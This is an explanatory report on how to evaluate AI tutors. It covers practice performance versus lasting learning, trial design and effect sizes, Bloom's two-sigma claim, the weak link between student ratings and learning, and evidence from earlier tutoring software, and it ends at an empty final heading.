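# Evaluating AI tutors: lasting learning versus engagement and satisfaction

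## AI tutors, learning and the terms of a trial

An AI tutor is software built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that helps a student learn through conversation, hints or feedback. A student can do well while the tutor is available and still learn very little, so practice scores alone can make an ineffective tutor look successful. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Unrestricted access to the model GPT-4 raised performance during practice by 48 percent, but on the exam that followed, taken without AI, the students who had used it did 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI.

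Researchers still know little about whether AI tutors produce lasting learning that students can use on their own. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who review this research at Stanford, counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence on generative AI in education. They concluded that the evidence does not yet show whether AI tools can produce long-term learning gains.

### Three forms of AI tutor

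A student who asks a general chatbot such as ChatGPT for the solution to a homework problem will usually get it. A guarded tutor runs on the same kind of model but has instructions to give hints, ask questions and withhold the answer. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode that makes ChatGPT a guarded tutor. *Introducing study mode* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as step-by-step guidance in place of quick answers, though OpenAI warns on its help page that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer anyway.

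Other developers put the tutor inside practice software, next to the exercises. Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is a chat window on the exercise page. It withholds answers and gives hints about the problem on the screen. On the British mathematics platform Eedi, a chat opens when a student's wrong answer points to a misconception. Embedded tutors like these are usually guarded as well. They also come with a large supply of exercises, so a student's improvement may come almost entirely from the exercises rather than the chat.

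The OECD (2026) distinguishes fairly sharply between general-purpose AI tools and tools designed for teaching. It reports that students with general-purpose tools produce better work but lose that advantage, or do worse, in exams without AI, while students with teaching tools tend to sustain their improvement. Walker and colleagues are more cautious. They found that educational tools do not always beat general chatbots, and they cite American college students who studied unfamiliar material with a general chatbot and did better on tests taken without it.

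The record may be mixed partly because two students can get very different tutoring from the same product, depending on how they use it. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, gave adults an assistant for Connect Four and Othello puzzles that would coach them or give them the next move on request. The participants then solved similar puzzles alone. Those who had typed out their reasoning tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who had asked outright for the move tended to do worse (−0.22). These are correlations, and people who were already better at the games may have been more likely to type out their reasoning.

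### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "performance" for what an observer can measure during or right after practice, which varies with temporary conditions, and "learning" for lasting changes in what a person knows or can do.

Learning can occur without any improvement in performance, and performance can improve without lasting learning. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food there until day 11, and until then those rats made as many errors as rats that never found any. Once the food appeared, their errors fell almost immediately to the level of rats that had found food all along, so they had been learning the maze before their performance showed it.

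The opposite case matters more for tutoring. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to find the volumes of four differently shaped solids. Some did all the problems on one shape before the next, while others got the shapes in mixed order. The people who took one shape at a time solved more problems during practice. A week later the mixed-order group did better, so a researcher who had measured only performance during practice would have recommended the wrong method.

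An AI tutor makes practice go more smoothly, and practice scores can mislead when practice goes smoothly. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, worry about students who hand over work that would have taught them something, such as checking a draft against the marking criteria. They grant that offloading can also help by freeing working memory for other parts of a task. Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger, and they ask researchers to test for retention and transfer.

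Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years. Transfer is the ability to apply them in situations unlike those in which they were taught, and it can be near or far. Li and colleagues tested near transfer with new board positions that called for the same strategic ideas. Far transfer would mean carrying a skill into a quite different field. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a report on a classroom trial by Google and Eedi, instead measured whether students who had made a mistake and received help then succeeded on the next unit.

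Ines, an invented fourteen-year-old student, is learning to calculate percentage changes. Before any teaching, she gets 6 questions out of 20 right. She practises for an hour with an AI tutor and gets 18 out of 20, though some of that score is due to the tutor's help. That afternoon, while the method is still fresh in her mind, she answers 20 new questions of the same kind without help and scores 13. Four weeks later she takes another such test, again without help, and scores 9. That test also has five extra questions that give the sale price of a coat and ask for the original price, and she solves one of them. So she has retained a little and can transfer hardly any of it. Her apparent gain depends on when it is measured, since her score tripled during practice but was only 50% above its starting level four weeks later.

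We can't safely attribute even the 9 to the tutor. Ines's class may have gone back to percentages during those four weeks, and the first test gave her a little practice. To isolate the tutor's effect, we would need to know how she would have scored without it, and nobody can observe that.

### Random assignment and effect size

Researchers get around the problem by comparing groups. They randomly assign students either to use the tutor or to join a control group that doesn't, and later give both groups the same test. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in things nobody measured, such as ambition or help at home. If students chose for themselves, the more motivated ones might pick the tutor, and they would have done better anyway.

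The draw can still favor one group by chance, so a careful report gives a range around its estimate. In the Google and Eedi trial, help from a human tutor raised success on the next unit by an estimated 4.6 percentage points compared with fixed written hints, with a range from −0.7 to +9.7. Human tutoring probably helped more than the hints, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

Giving an AI tutor to some pupils in a class and not others is often impractical, so researchers randomly assign whole classes, grades or schools instead. This is called a cluster randomised trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where one or two of the three grades in each school were randomly chosen to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included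 small-group teaching, worksheets and several rival practice programs. The trial therefore compares one package with a mixture of others and cannot isolate the effect of the AI.

Tests have different scales, and a gain of 3 points means little until one knows how widely scores spread. The effect size deals with this by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average:

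effect size = (average of tutored group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation of scores

On a test with an SD of 15, a gain of 3 points is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 58th. The same gain would move a student from the 90th percentile only to about the 93rd, because fewer students have scores near that level. The two groups' scores would still overlap heavily. A randomly chosen tutored student would outscore a randomly chosen control student about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the tutor had no effect.

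Two trials with the same gain in points can have different effect sizes, because an effect size also depends on how much the students' scores vary. A 3-point gain is 0.20 SD when the SD is 15, but 0.30 SD when the SD is 10, as it might be among students of similar attainment, such as a remedial group.

### The effect of the offer and the effect on users

Many students who have access to a tutor do not use one. In a Toronto trial that offered struggling pupils online sessions at home with a human tutor, only 45 percent of those assigned to the offer attended a first session in the first year, according to *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (2026). Dropping the others from the analysis would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the families who turn up differ from those who don't.

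The intention-to-treat estimate compares all the students assigned to be offered the tutor with all those in the control group, whether or not they used it, so it measures the effect of the offer. It can also be used to calculate the effect on users. Suppose a school offers a tutor to 100 students, 40 of them use it, and the 100 finish the year an average of 0.06 SD ahead of the control group. If the offer did nothing for the 60 who never used the tutor, the whole difference comes from the 40 who did, and their average gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.40 = 0.15 SD. If some control students also use the tutor, the divisor becomes the difference between the two groups' usage rates.

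The calculation depends on that "if", because teachers may reorganise their lessons around the new software, which can help or hurt students who never use it. If the 60 non-users in the example had each gained 0.02 SD in this way, their gains would account for 0.012 of the 0.06, and the gain for users would fall to 0.12. The result is also weak evidence about the students who declined, who might have benefited more or less from the tutor than those who used it.

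"Use" also needs a definition, because the estimated effect can depend on it. Oreopoulos and Low estimate the effect of assignment at about 0.06 SD per school year, and about 0.08 SD in the second year. For a full year of active participation in that second year, they give an implied effect of 0.14 SD. That year, 96 percent of the assigned students sent Khanmigo at least one message, so counting one message as use would give an estimate only a little over 0.08 SD (0.08 ÷ 0.96). The 0.14 figure describes active participation in the whole programme, including exercises, and is not the effect of talking to the AI alone.

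Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers the larger figure, 0.14, which he calls "the number I want to anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. That is defensible for a school confident that its students will take part all year. A district deciding whether to adopt the program should look first at the intention-to-treat estimate, because the district's results will include students who stop taking part.

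### Bloom's two sigma

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, or sigmas, enough to take an average student to the 98th percentile. He challenged educators to find an affordable method that worked nearly as well. Khan launched Khanmigo in 2023 with a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

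The evidence for Bloom's two-sigma claim was thin. *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (von Hippel, 2024) shows that it came down to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. The famous graph in Bloom's essay was a freehand illustration not based on data. A survey that Bloom named as the source for his table of effects estimated the effect of tutoring at 0.40 SD.

Anania and Burke ran small but well-designed experiments. They randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", in which the class is taught together but pupils get corrective feedback and further testing. The tutored pupils finished about two SD ahead of the ordinary classes. But they had spent only three weeks on probability or map-making, topics chosen because the pupils knew nothing about them, and the test covered just that material.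 The size of the measured effect depends heavily on the kind of test. A 1982 review of tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.84 SD on tests the researchers wrote themselves and 0.27 SD on broader standardised ones.

The tutored pupils also received feedback and a second quiz if they scored below 80 percent on a unit quiz (90 percent in Burke's study), which by Burke's estimate added about an hour of instruction a week. Pupils in the mastery-learning group, who had feedback and retesting but no tutor, finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the ordinary classes. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the two-sigma gain for the tutoring, including any effect of the tutors' special training. The final test came at the end of the three weeks, so the two-sigma result doesn't show how much the pupils still knew a month later.

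Nobody has replicated the two-sigma effect. A 2020 review of 96 randomised tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.37 SD, and none of the studies had a two-sigma effect. Von Hippel puts the typical effect of an intense, well-designed programme at about a third of a standard deviation on broad tests. That is a much fairer benchmark for an AI tutor, and it is already above the 0.05 to 0.20 SD usual for earlier mathematics practice software.

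## What learners' ratings say about learning

Developers and schools collect a lot of satisfaction data because trials with exams are slow and expensive, while asking students how much they learned costs almost nothing. Satisfaction data covers anything learners say about a lesson or product, including how much they think it taught them. It could replace a test only if students can tell how much they have learned, but often they can't, and they tend to overrate teaching that feels easy.

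### An experiment with physics students

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known demonstration and predates chatbots. The researchers compared a polished lecture with active teaching in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In week 12 of the semester, they randomly split each course into two groups for two class meetings. One group had the lecture and the other had active teaching for the first meeting, on static equilibrium. The groups swapped for the second, on fluids, so each of the 149 students experienced both methods.

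Both versions used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor solved the problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around and helped, and then saw the same solution the lecture group saw.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. The instructors had not seen the test, and its author had seen only a list of learning objectives. Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after active teaching than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 SD lower. They were also keener to have all their physics classes taught as lectures than through active teaching, so a department that chose between the two methods by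 survey would have picked the one that led to lower test scores.

The test came minutes after the class, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage of active teaching lasted. Students also don't always prefer the method that teaches them less. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students, in which active teaching raised both test scores (by 0.27 SD) and the feeling of learning (by 0.56 SD). These students had already worked in teams during their first year, and they spent only a minute or two on each question before the instructor explained it, so they may have struggled less than the physics students.

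Even the medical students' sense of how much they had learned was a poor guide to who had learned more. For those with above-median grades, the active session raised the feeling of learning by 0.48 SD but test scores by only 0.05 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Why easy lessons feel productive

Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of their students afterwards. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

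Psychologists call this sense of ease fluency, and people readily mistake it for learning. In a 2013 experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, students watched one of two five-minute videos of a lecturer, who spoke smoothly in one and spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact in the other. Those who saw the smooth lecture thought they would remember more, but the two groups remembered the same amount. Fluency may mislead beginners most, because spotting gaps in your understanding of a subject takes some knowledge of it. In the Harvard experiment, students' sense of how much they had learned matched their test scores better if they had started out knowing more physics.

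Ease can also be a bad sign. The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder and less successful at the time but improve long-term learning. Examples include self-testing and the mixed-order practice that helped Rohrer and Taylor's students a week later. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students either reread a passage or try to recall it. The rereaders did better on a test five minutes later, but those who had practised recalling the passage did better after a week.

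Spacing, or spreading out encounters with a topic, works in a similar way. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by a dozen artists, either one artist at a time or with the artists mixed, so that each artist's works were spaced out. People recognised an artist's style better when they had seen the works spaced out, yet most thought that seeing one artist at a time had worked at least as well.

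Difficulty often comes from bad teaching. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, give the example of a badly organised lecture, which makes things harder for students and is unlikely to teach them more. If a guarded AI tutor asks a student for another attempt and she gives it two stars out of five, the rating doesn't show whether she was annoyed at having to think or at a pointless question.

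It also matters when learners are asked. Ines, the invented student who practiced percentage problems, would probably have given her tutor five stars at the end of the practice hour. She could not have known then how much worse she would do on her own four weeks later.

### Course ratings and later courses

Universities have used satisfaction surveys for much longer than AI companies have. Nearly all North American colleges ask students to rate their instructors, and many use the ratings when deciding promotions. To test whether these ratings reflect learning, researchers study large courses divided into sections, where different instructors teach the same material and every student takes the same final exam. If students learn more from the instructors they rate highly, those instructors' sections should score higher on the exam.

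For decades, the standard view was that learners' ratings reflect how much they learn. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between a course section's ratings and its exam results. That would mean ratings account for about 18 percent of the variation in exam results between sections.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 such studies and found a much weaker relationship, with a simple pooled correlation of 0.23. Many of the studies covered fewer than ten sections, and in a study that small, only a large correlation is statistically significant. Journals prefer significant results, so the small studies that were published probably exaggerated the relationship. Correcting for this lowered the correlation to about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1 percent of the variation. In the 34 studies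 that also adjusted for students' prior knowledge or ability, essentially no relationship remained, with corrected estimates ranging from −0.06 to 0.08.

A final exam still measures only what students know when the course ends. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, followed students into later courses, using records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to instructors at random, gives every section of a course the same exam, and requires all students to take the follow-on courses. For each instructor of introductory calculus, Carrell and West estimated how much their teaching added to students' results in that course, and how much it added to results in later courses that build on calculus.

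They then ranked the instructors on both measures and compared the rankings with the students' ratings. Students of highly rated instructors tended to do better in the introductory course (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later ones (−0.31). The instructor who ranked last for later results was sixth in the ratings. The effect on any one student was small, since an instructor one standard deviation better than average raised results by only about 0.05 SD on either measure. But a college that promoted instructors by their ratings would have slightly favored those who prepared students less well for later courses.

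Kornell and Hausman report the same pattern at Bocconi University in Italy, where Braga and colleagues followed about 1,200 students of management, economics and law. No one is sure why it happens. The Air Force instructors saw the exam in advance, and some may have drilled their students for it at the expense of deeper understanding. Kornell and Hausman speculate that the instructors who most improved later results had introduced desirable difficulties. On either explanation, the introductory exam was a misleading measure of lasting learning, and a test taken without AI at the end of an AI-tutored course could be misleading in the same way.

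### Ease and reasoning with chatbots

Early experiments with chatbots found a similar gap between how hard the work felt and how good it was. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen using either ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, or Google, and asked them to write a recommendation with reasons. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort but justified their recommendations with weaker reasoning. The task took only about 20 minutes, and the researchers judged the quality of the written arguments, so the result provides little evidence of what the students remembered.

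*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 laboratory experiment with 117 university students in China who were writing in English. One group had ChatGPT, one had a human expert, one had a set of writing tools, and one had no support. ChatGPT improved the students' essays but did not significantly raise their motivation or their ability to transfer what they had learned.

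Fan and colleagues suggest that students who use a chatbot may become metacognitively lazy, leaving the AI to plan the work and check whether they have understood it. Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, is sceptical of the experiment's design but finds the concept useful. If the concept is right, it also makes surveys a less reliable measure of learning, because a student who has stopped checking her own understanding has little basis for judging how much she learned.

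Larger experiments have since supported part of this. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, who learned about a topic from either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web search and then wrote advice about it. Chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and more generic. Giving them a version of ChatGPT with links to its sources didn't help, perhaps because only about a quarter of them clicked on one, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

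The chatbot users in these experiments learned less and also felt that they had, so they judged their learning more accurately than the Harvard physics students did. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, however, the students whose exam results suffered after practising with GPT-4 did not think they had learned less. Satisfaction and learning sometimes rise together. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates enjoyed the work more with AI and also scored higher a week later, when they worked without it. A good rating is therefore compatible with more learning, less learning or no difference.

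### What a satisfaction survey is good for

Students' opinions are still worth asking for, because enjoyment can affect how long they persist with a subject. Carrell and West cite Hoffmann and Oreopoulos (2009), who found that students' opinions of a professor affected whether they dropped the course and whether they took more courses in the same subject. The Air Force Academy data could not have shown this benefit, because students there had to continue with calculus whether they liked it or not. Most AI tutors are much easier to abandon than a compulsory course, and a student who gives up on a tutor after a week will not get much from it, however well designed its hints are.

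Surveys are also a good way to find faults. Students know better than anyone whether a hint made sense to them, and they will notice when the chat freezes or the tutor marks a correct answer wrong. A specific question ("Was there a hint you didn't understand?") with room for a comment is far more useful here than an average star rating. The average can change for reasons unrelated to teaching. Kornell and Hausman mention an experiment in which instructors got higher ratings after students had been offered chocolate.

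They would still keep student ratings, because instructors who expect to be rated probably prepare more carefully. They recommend combining ratings with observation by expert teachers and, where possible, with measures of what students know after the course ends. This seems right for AI tutors too, because developers who tune a tutor only to raise its ratings may remove the difficulties that helped students learn.

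If ratings fall after a tutor becomes stricter about giving answers, it is worth reading the comments and running a test before deciding whether to reverse the change, because students can come to appreciate harder teaching. When Armbruster and colleagues added daily quizzes and group problem-solving to a biology course, students called the course more challenging but rated the instructor more highly, and their exam results improved.

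Explaining the purpose of the difficulty may help. Deslauriers and colleagues had an instructor open a later course with a 20-minute talk on why active learning can feel worse than it is, and by the end of the semester over 65 percent of the students said their opinion of its effectiveness had improved. Some would probably have changed their minds without the talk. The researchers also advise giving an early exam so that students can see how much they have learned. A school using an AI tutor could similarly give a short test without AI before the survey, so that students have better evidence than ease on which to base their answers.

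## Trials of tutoring software before chatbots

Schools were using computer tutors by the late 1960s, so researchers had been evaluating them for decades before chatbots arrived. The better programs often looked as good as a human tutor in small studies, but large trials with independent tests usually found much smaller gains, and some found none.

### How an intelligent tutoring system works

The simplest practice programs set a question, mark the answer and show a prewritten comment. An intelligent tutoring system also tracks the student's steps toward the answer. To do this, it needs a model of the skill that lists the small pieces of knowledge a problem requires and, often, common mistakes.

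Suppose Ines must find the percentage increase when the price of a coat goes up from $40 to $50. The model might break this into finding the difference ($10), dividing it by the original price (10 ÷ 40) and converting the result to a percentage (25 percent). If she types 10 ÷ 50, the program can match her step to the known error of dividing by the new price and show the hint written for it. A program that checks only final answers could only tell her that 20 percent is wrong.

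Her steps also help the program estimate which skills she has. Cognitive Tutor, a family of mathematics programs that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, uses such estimates to choose each student's next problem until she has mastered all the target skills, as *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) explains. A common way to make the estimate is called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Say the program starts with a 40 percent chance that Ines knows which price to divide by. It assumes that students who know this get the step right 90 percent of the time, and that the rest guess right 20 percent of the time. If she gets it right, the estimate becomes

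(0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.75

The program then adjusts for the chance that she has just learned the skill by practising it. If that chance is 20 percent, the estimate rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. A second correct step raises it to about 0.96. Programs of this kind often count a skill as mastered at 0.95, so she would move on. A mistake on the second step would have lowered the estimate to about 0.47.

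This is a sensible way to choose problems but a poor measure of lasting learning, because the standard version of the model leaves out forgetting. A skill that Ines mastered in October still counts as mastered in March. A developer's count of "mastered" skills therefore measures performance during practice.

### Large averages from small studies

In 2011 Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist, pooled studies of human and computer tutoring. Programs that gave feedback on each step raised test scores by an average of 0.76 SD, nearly as much as human tutors did (0.79 SD). Programs that responded only to answers raised them by 0.31 SD, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. The average for human tutors falls to 0.68 SD without Joanne Anania's dissertation, one of the two behind Bloom's two-sigma claim.

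In *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Kulik and Fletcher (2016) narrowed about 550 reports to 50 evaluations that compared an intelligent tutoring system with conventional teaching. Students who used the software did better in 46 of them. The median effect was 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. Kulik and Fletcher put the typical effect of human tutors at about 0.4 SD and concluded that developers had already built software that matched them.

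That median weights every evaluation equally, so a trial of Cognitive Tutor with 9,840 students counts no more than a study of 24 navy trainees, co-written by Fletcher, which found the largest effect of all (3.18 SD). When Kulik and Fletcher gave more weight to larger studies, the average effect fell to about 0.50 SD. They preferred equal weights because nearly all the large studies tested one program, Cognitive Tutor, and used standardised tests. This is a fair reason, but the main weakness of the median is that effects were generally smaller in these large studies with standardised tests.

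### Who wrote the test

In 38 of the 50 evaluations, students took only a locally developed test, often written by people who had built the software or were studying it. The average effect was 0.73 SD in these evaluations and 0.13 SD in the nine that used only standardised tests, such as state or commercial exams. The choice of test was more strongly related to the results than anything else Kulik and Fletcher examined, including the length of the teaching and whether students had been assigned at random.

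The two sets of studies differed in other ways, however. The standardised tests mostly came from large trials of Cognitive Tutor in school mathematics, and the program might have been weaker than the others or harder to run in many schools at once. Giving the same students both kinds of test avoids this problem. Three studies of Cognitive Tutor or its forerunner did so, and Kulik and Fletcher report these effects:

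| Students | Effect on locally developed test | Effect on standardised test or questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth-grade algebra, 1993–94 | 0.99 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Seventh-grade pre-algebra, 2000–01 | 0.71 SD | 0.18 SD |
| Eighth-grade pre-algebra, 2001–02 | 0.28 SD | 0.13 SD |

The average gap in these three studies is about 0.44 SD, compared with 0.60 SD between the two sets of studies. Three studies aren't many, but they suggest that most of the difference comes from the test itself.

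The same learning can produce a smaller effect on a standardised test than on a test of only the material taught. For example, a tutor might raise students' success on percentage questions from 50 to 75 percent and change nothing else. On a 20-question percentages test, the students would gain 5 points, or 1.0 SD if scores have an SD of 5. On a 40-question state exam with four percentage questions, they would gain one point, or about 0.13 SD if scores have an SD of 8.

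Kulik and Fletcher defend the locally developed tests on similar grounds. Cognitive Tutor was designed to teach problem solving, and the multiple-choice exams emphasised recognising the right answer, so they may not have measured much of what students gained. Kulik and Fletcher think evaluators should use both kinds of test.

A less innocent explanation is that some tests cover material that only the tutored group has studied, which makes a large effect almost inevitable. Slavin and Madden (2011) compared such tests with tests of content that both groups had studied equally, and found much larger effects on the first kind in every comparison. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the lessons, but a test can favor the tutored group without reusing any. A test author who has worked on the software for years may choose its notation and types of problem simply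 because they seem natural.

Evaluations of other educational programmes show the same pattern. Cheung and Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes, as summarised in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021). Effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, in small studies as in large ones, and in published studies as in unpublished ones. Many early evaluations of computer tutors were small published studies that used the experimenters' own tests.

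In 2023 Wolf and Harbatkin examined whether study quality might explain the gap between results on tests made by a programme's developers or evaluators and results on tests made by outsiders. They used 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes from the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, according to EdCentral. The gap remained after they allowed for study quality and the type of programme, and within a single study it was between 0.24 and 0.32 SD. They concluded that the two kinds of test measure abilities that overlap very little. If they are right, a school judged on a state exam learns very little from a developer's own test.

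Nobody has fully explained why programmes show larger effects on researchers' own tests than on independent ones. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed students' answers to individual questions in 32 randomised trials. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on researchers' own. A programme that improved a broad ability should help about equally on every question that draws on it. Effects varied more between questions on the researchers' tests, and this variation accounted for about 15 percent of the gap. In one vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect for the word "settle" was over 3 SD, even though the programme reportedly hadn't taught that word directly. In another trial they cite, dropping one question cut the estimated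 effect by 40 percent.

Who pays for the study also matters. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared evaluations of the same programme and found effects 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or funded the work. They also found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. Using an independent test can't correct for that, because the unpublished studies may have used one too.

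### Large trials in American schools

The US Congress ordered one of the largest trials of educational software. In *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) tested 16 products, chosen through a competition, for first- and fourth-grade reading, sixth-grade mathematics and algebra. The trial included 439 teachers in 132 schools, and within each school the researchers randomly assigned teachers to use a product or not. The Institute of Education Sciences (2009) reported that test scores in the two sets of classrooms did not differ significantly after the 2004–05 school year.

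The researchers continued for a second year with ten of the products, in case teachers needed more time. Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) again found no significant difference in any of the four groups. One product, LeapTrack for fourth-grade reading, had a significant positive effect, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. But even if none of the ten products had any effect, testing each one separately at the usual 5 percent threshold would give about a one in five chance of finding a significant benefit for at least one. LeapTrack's result might be real, but it needed replication.

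Education Week (2009) reported that the two algebra products, one of which was Cognitive Tutor, produced gains about as large as LeapTrack's, but only with teachers who had used them for two years in a row. But Mathematica, the research firm that led the study, found no systematic link across all the products between teachers' experience and changes in the effects.

Pane and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. They matched similar middle and high schools in seven states and randomly chose one school in each pair to adopt the program for two years, while the other kept its existing algebra course. About 10,000 students took part each year. Kulik and Fletcher put the effect at −0.06 SD in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.20 SD in the second. The second-year gain was statistically significant in high schools but not in middle schools, where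 the estimate was about as large but less certain.

A different group of students took algebra in the second year, so the improvement can't have come from students using the software for longer. The most obvious explanation is that teachers had learned how to use it, but the trial did not randomize teachers' experience, so it can't rule out others. If Pane and colleagues had stopped after one year, their large, well-designed trial would have shown no benefit from the program.

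A much smaller study from 1993 suggests what teachers may have had to learn. One teacher who knew the geometry tutor well used the time it freed to walk around the room, helping students who were stuck and giving harder questions to the others. His students finished 0.96 SD ahead of the comparison group. Two teachers new to the software let it replace them and graded papers while the class worked, and their students finished 0.23 SD behind. The size of the difference means little with only three teachers, because the experienced one may have been a better teacher even without the software.

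Technical faults can also hide an effect. In a one-hour trial of a programming tutor in Hamburg, the software took up to a minute to respond on the first day, and students gained almost nothing (0.01 SD). After the researchers fixed the delay, students on a second day gained 0.31 SD.

ASSISTments requires less change from teachers than a new algebra course, since they use it to set mathematics homework, often from their usual textbook. Students get immediate feedback and hints, and the teacher gets a report on which problems the class found hard. Roschelle and colleagues (2016) tested it with 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 schools in Maine, where the state gives every seventh-grader a laptop. They randomly assigned schools to use ASSISTments or keep their existing homework practices. At the end of the year, students in the ASSISTments schools were 0.18 SD ahead on a standardised test, and those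 who had started with low scores gained most.

Feng and colleagues tried to replicate this in 63 schools in North Carolina, but the pandemic closed the schools in spring 2020. They later looked up the students' state test results from the end of eighth grade, a year after the programme. Students whose schools had used ASSISTments in seventh grade were still about 0.10 SD ahead. The effect is small, but few trials of educational software show whether gains last that long.

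### Mindspark and the comparison group

The largest effect in the well-known field trials comes from Mindspark, a practice program tested in India. It assesses what each student can already do and starts there, even if that is several grades below the class. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) held a lottery among 619 students in Delhi, mostly from government middle schools, for free places at after-school Mindspark centres. The centres offered 90-minute sessions six days a week, half on the software and half in small groups with a teaching assistant. After about four and a half months, lottery winners were ahead of lottery losers by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi (intention-to-treat estimates).

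The tests were independent of Mindspark's developer, so the result can't be explained by an exam designed to suit the software. The comparison group probably explains a good deal of it. Many of the students were years behind the curriculum, and the weakest third of those who lost the lottery made no measurable progress in mathematics during the trial. Lottery winners also got extra teaching time and a human instructor. The trial therefore shows that the software, extra time and instructor together were much better than school alone for students whose lessons were far too hard, but not that Mindspark would add 0.37 SD in a school where students can follow the lessons.

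Mindspark's results also show that an independent test can be too insensitive to detect learning. The program had no significant effect on students' school mathematics exam scores, and those exams covered grade-level material. A sixth-grader who has progressed from second-grade to third-grade arithmetic can still fail an exam on sixth-grade work.

The choice of comparison group matters just as much at college level. In a review that Kulik and Fletcher discuss, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2014) found that intelligent tutoring systems outperformed no teaching by 0.86 SD and conventional teaching by 0.37 SD, but did 0.25 SD worse than human tutors. A developer could truthfully quote the 0.86 figure, but very few colleges are choosing between software and no teaching.

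### The usual range

Oreopoulos and Low give a range of 0.05 to 0.20 SD for the effects found in field experiments on mathematics practice software. The effects of ASSISTments in Maine and the second year of Cognitive Tutor are near the top of that range, and the effect of Mindspark is well above it.

Intelligent tutoring systems have effects in the same range when the test is standardised. Of the 50 evaluations Kulik and Fletcher reviewed, eight covered school mathematics and used only standardised tests, and those eight had an average effect of 0.10 SD. VanLehn's averages suggest that step-by-step feedback may still be better than simple marking, but the advantage has been hard to detect on broad exams in ordinary schools. A new AI tutor with an effect of 0.7 SD on its developer's own test may therefore be no better than software from the 1990s.

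### Where the comparison with AI tutors may fail

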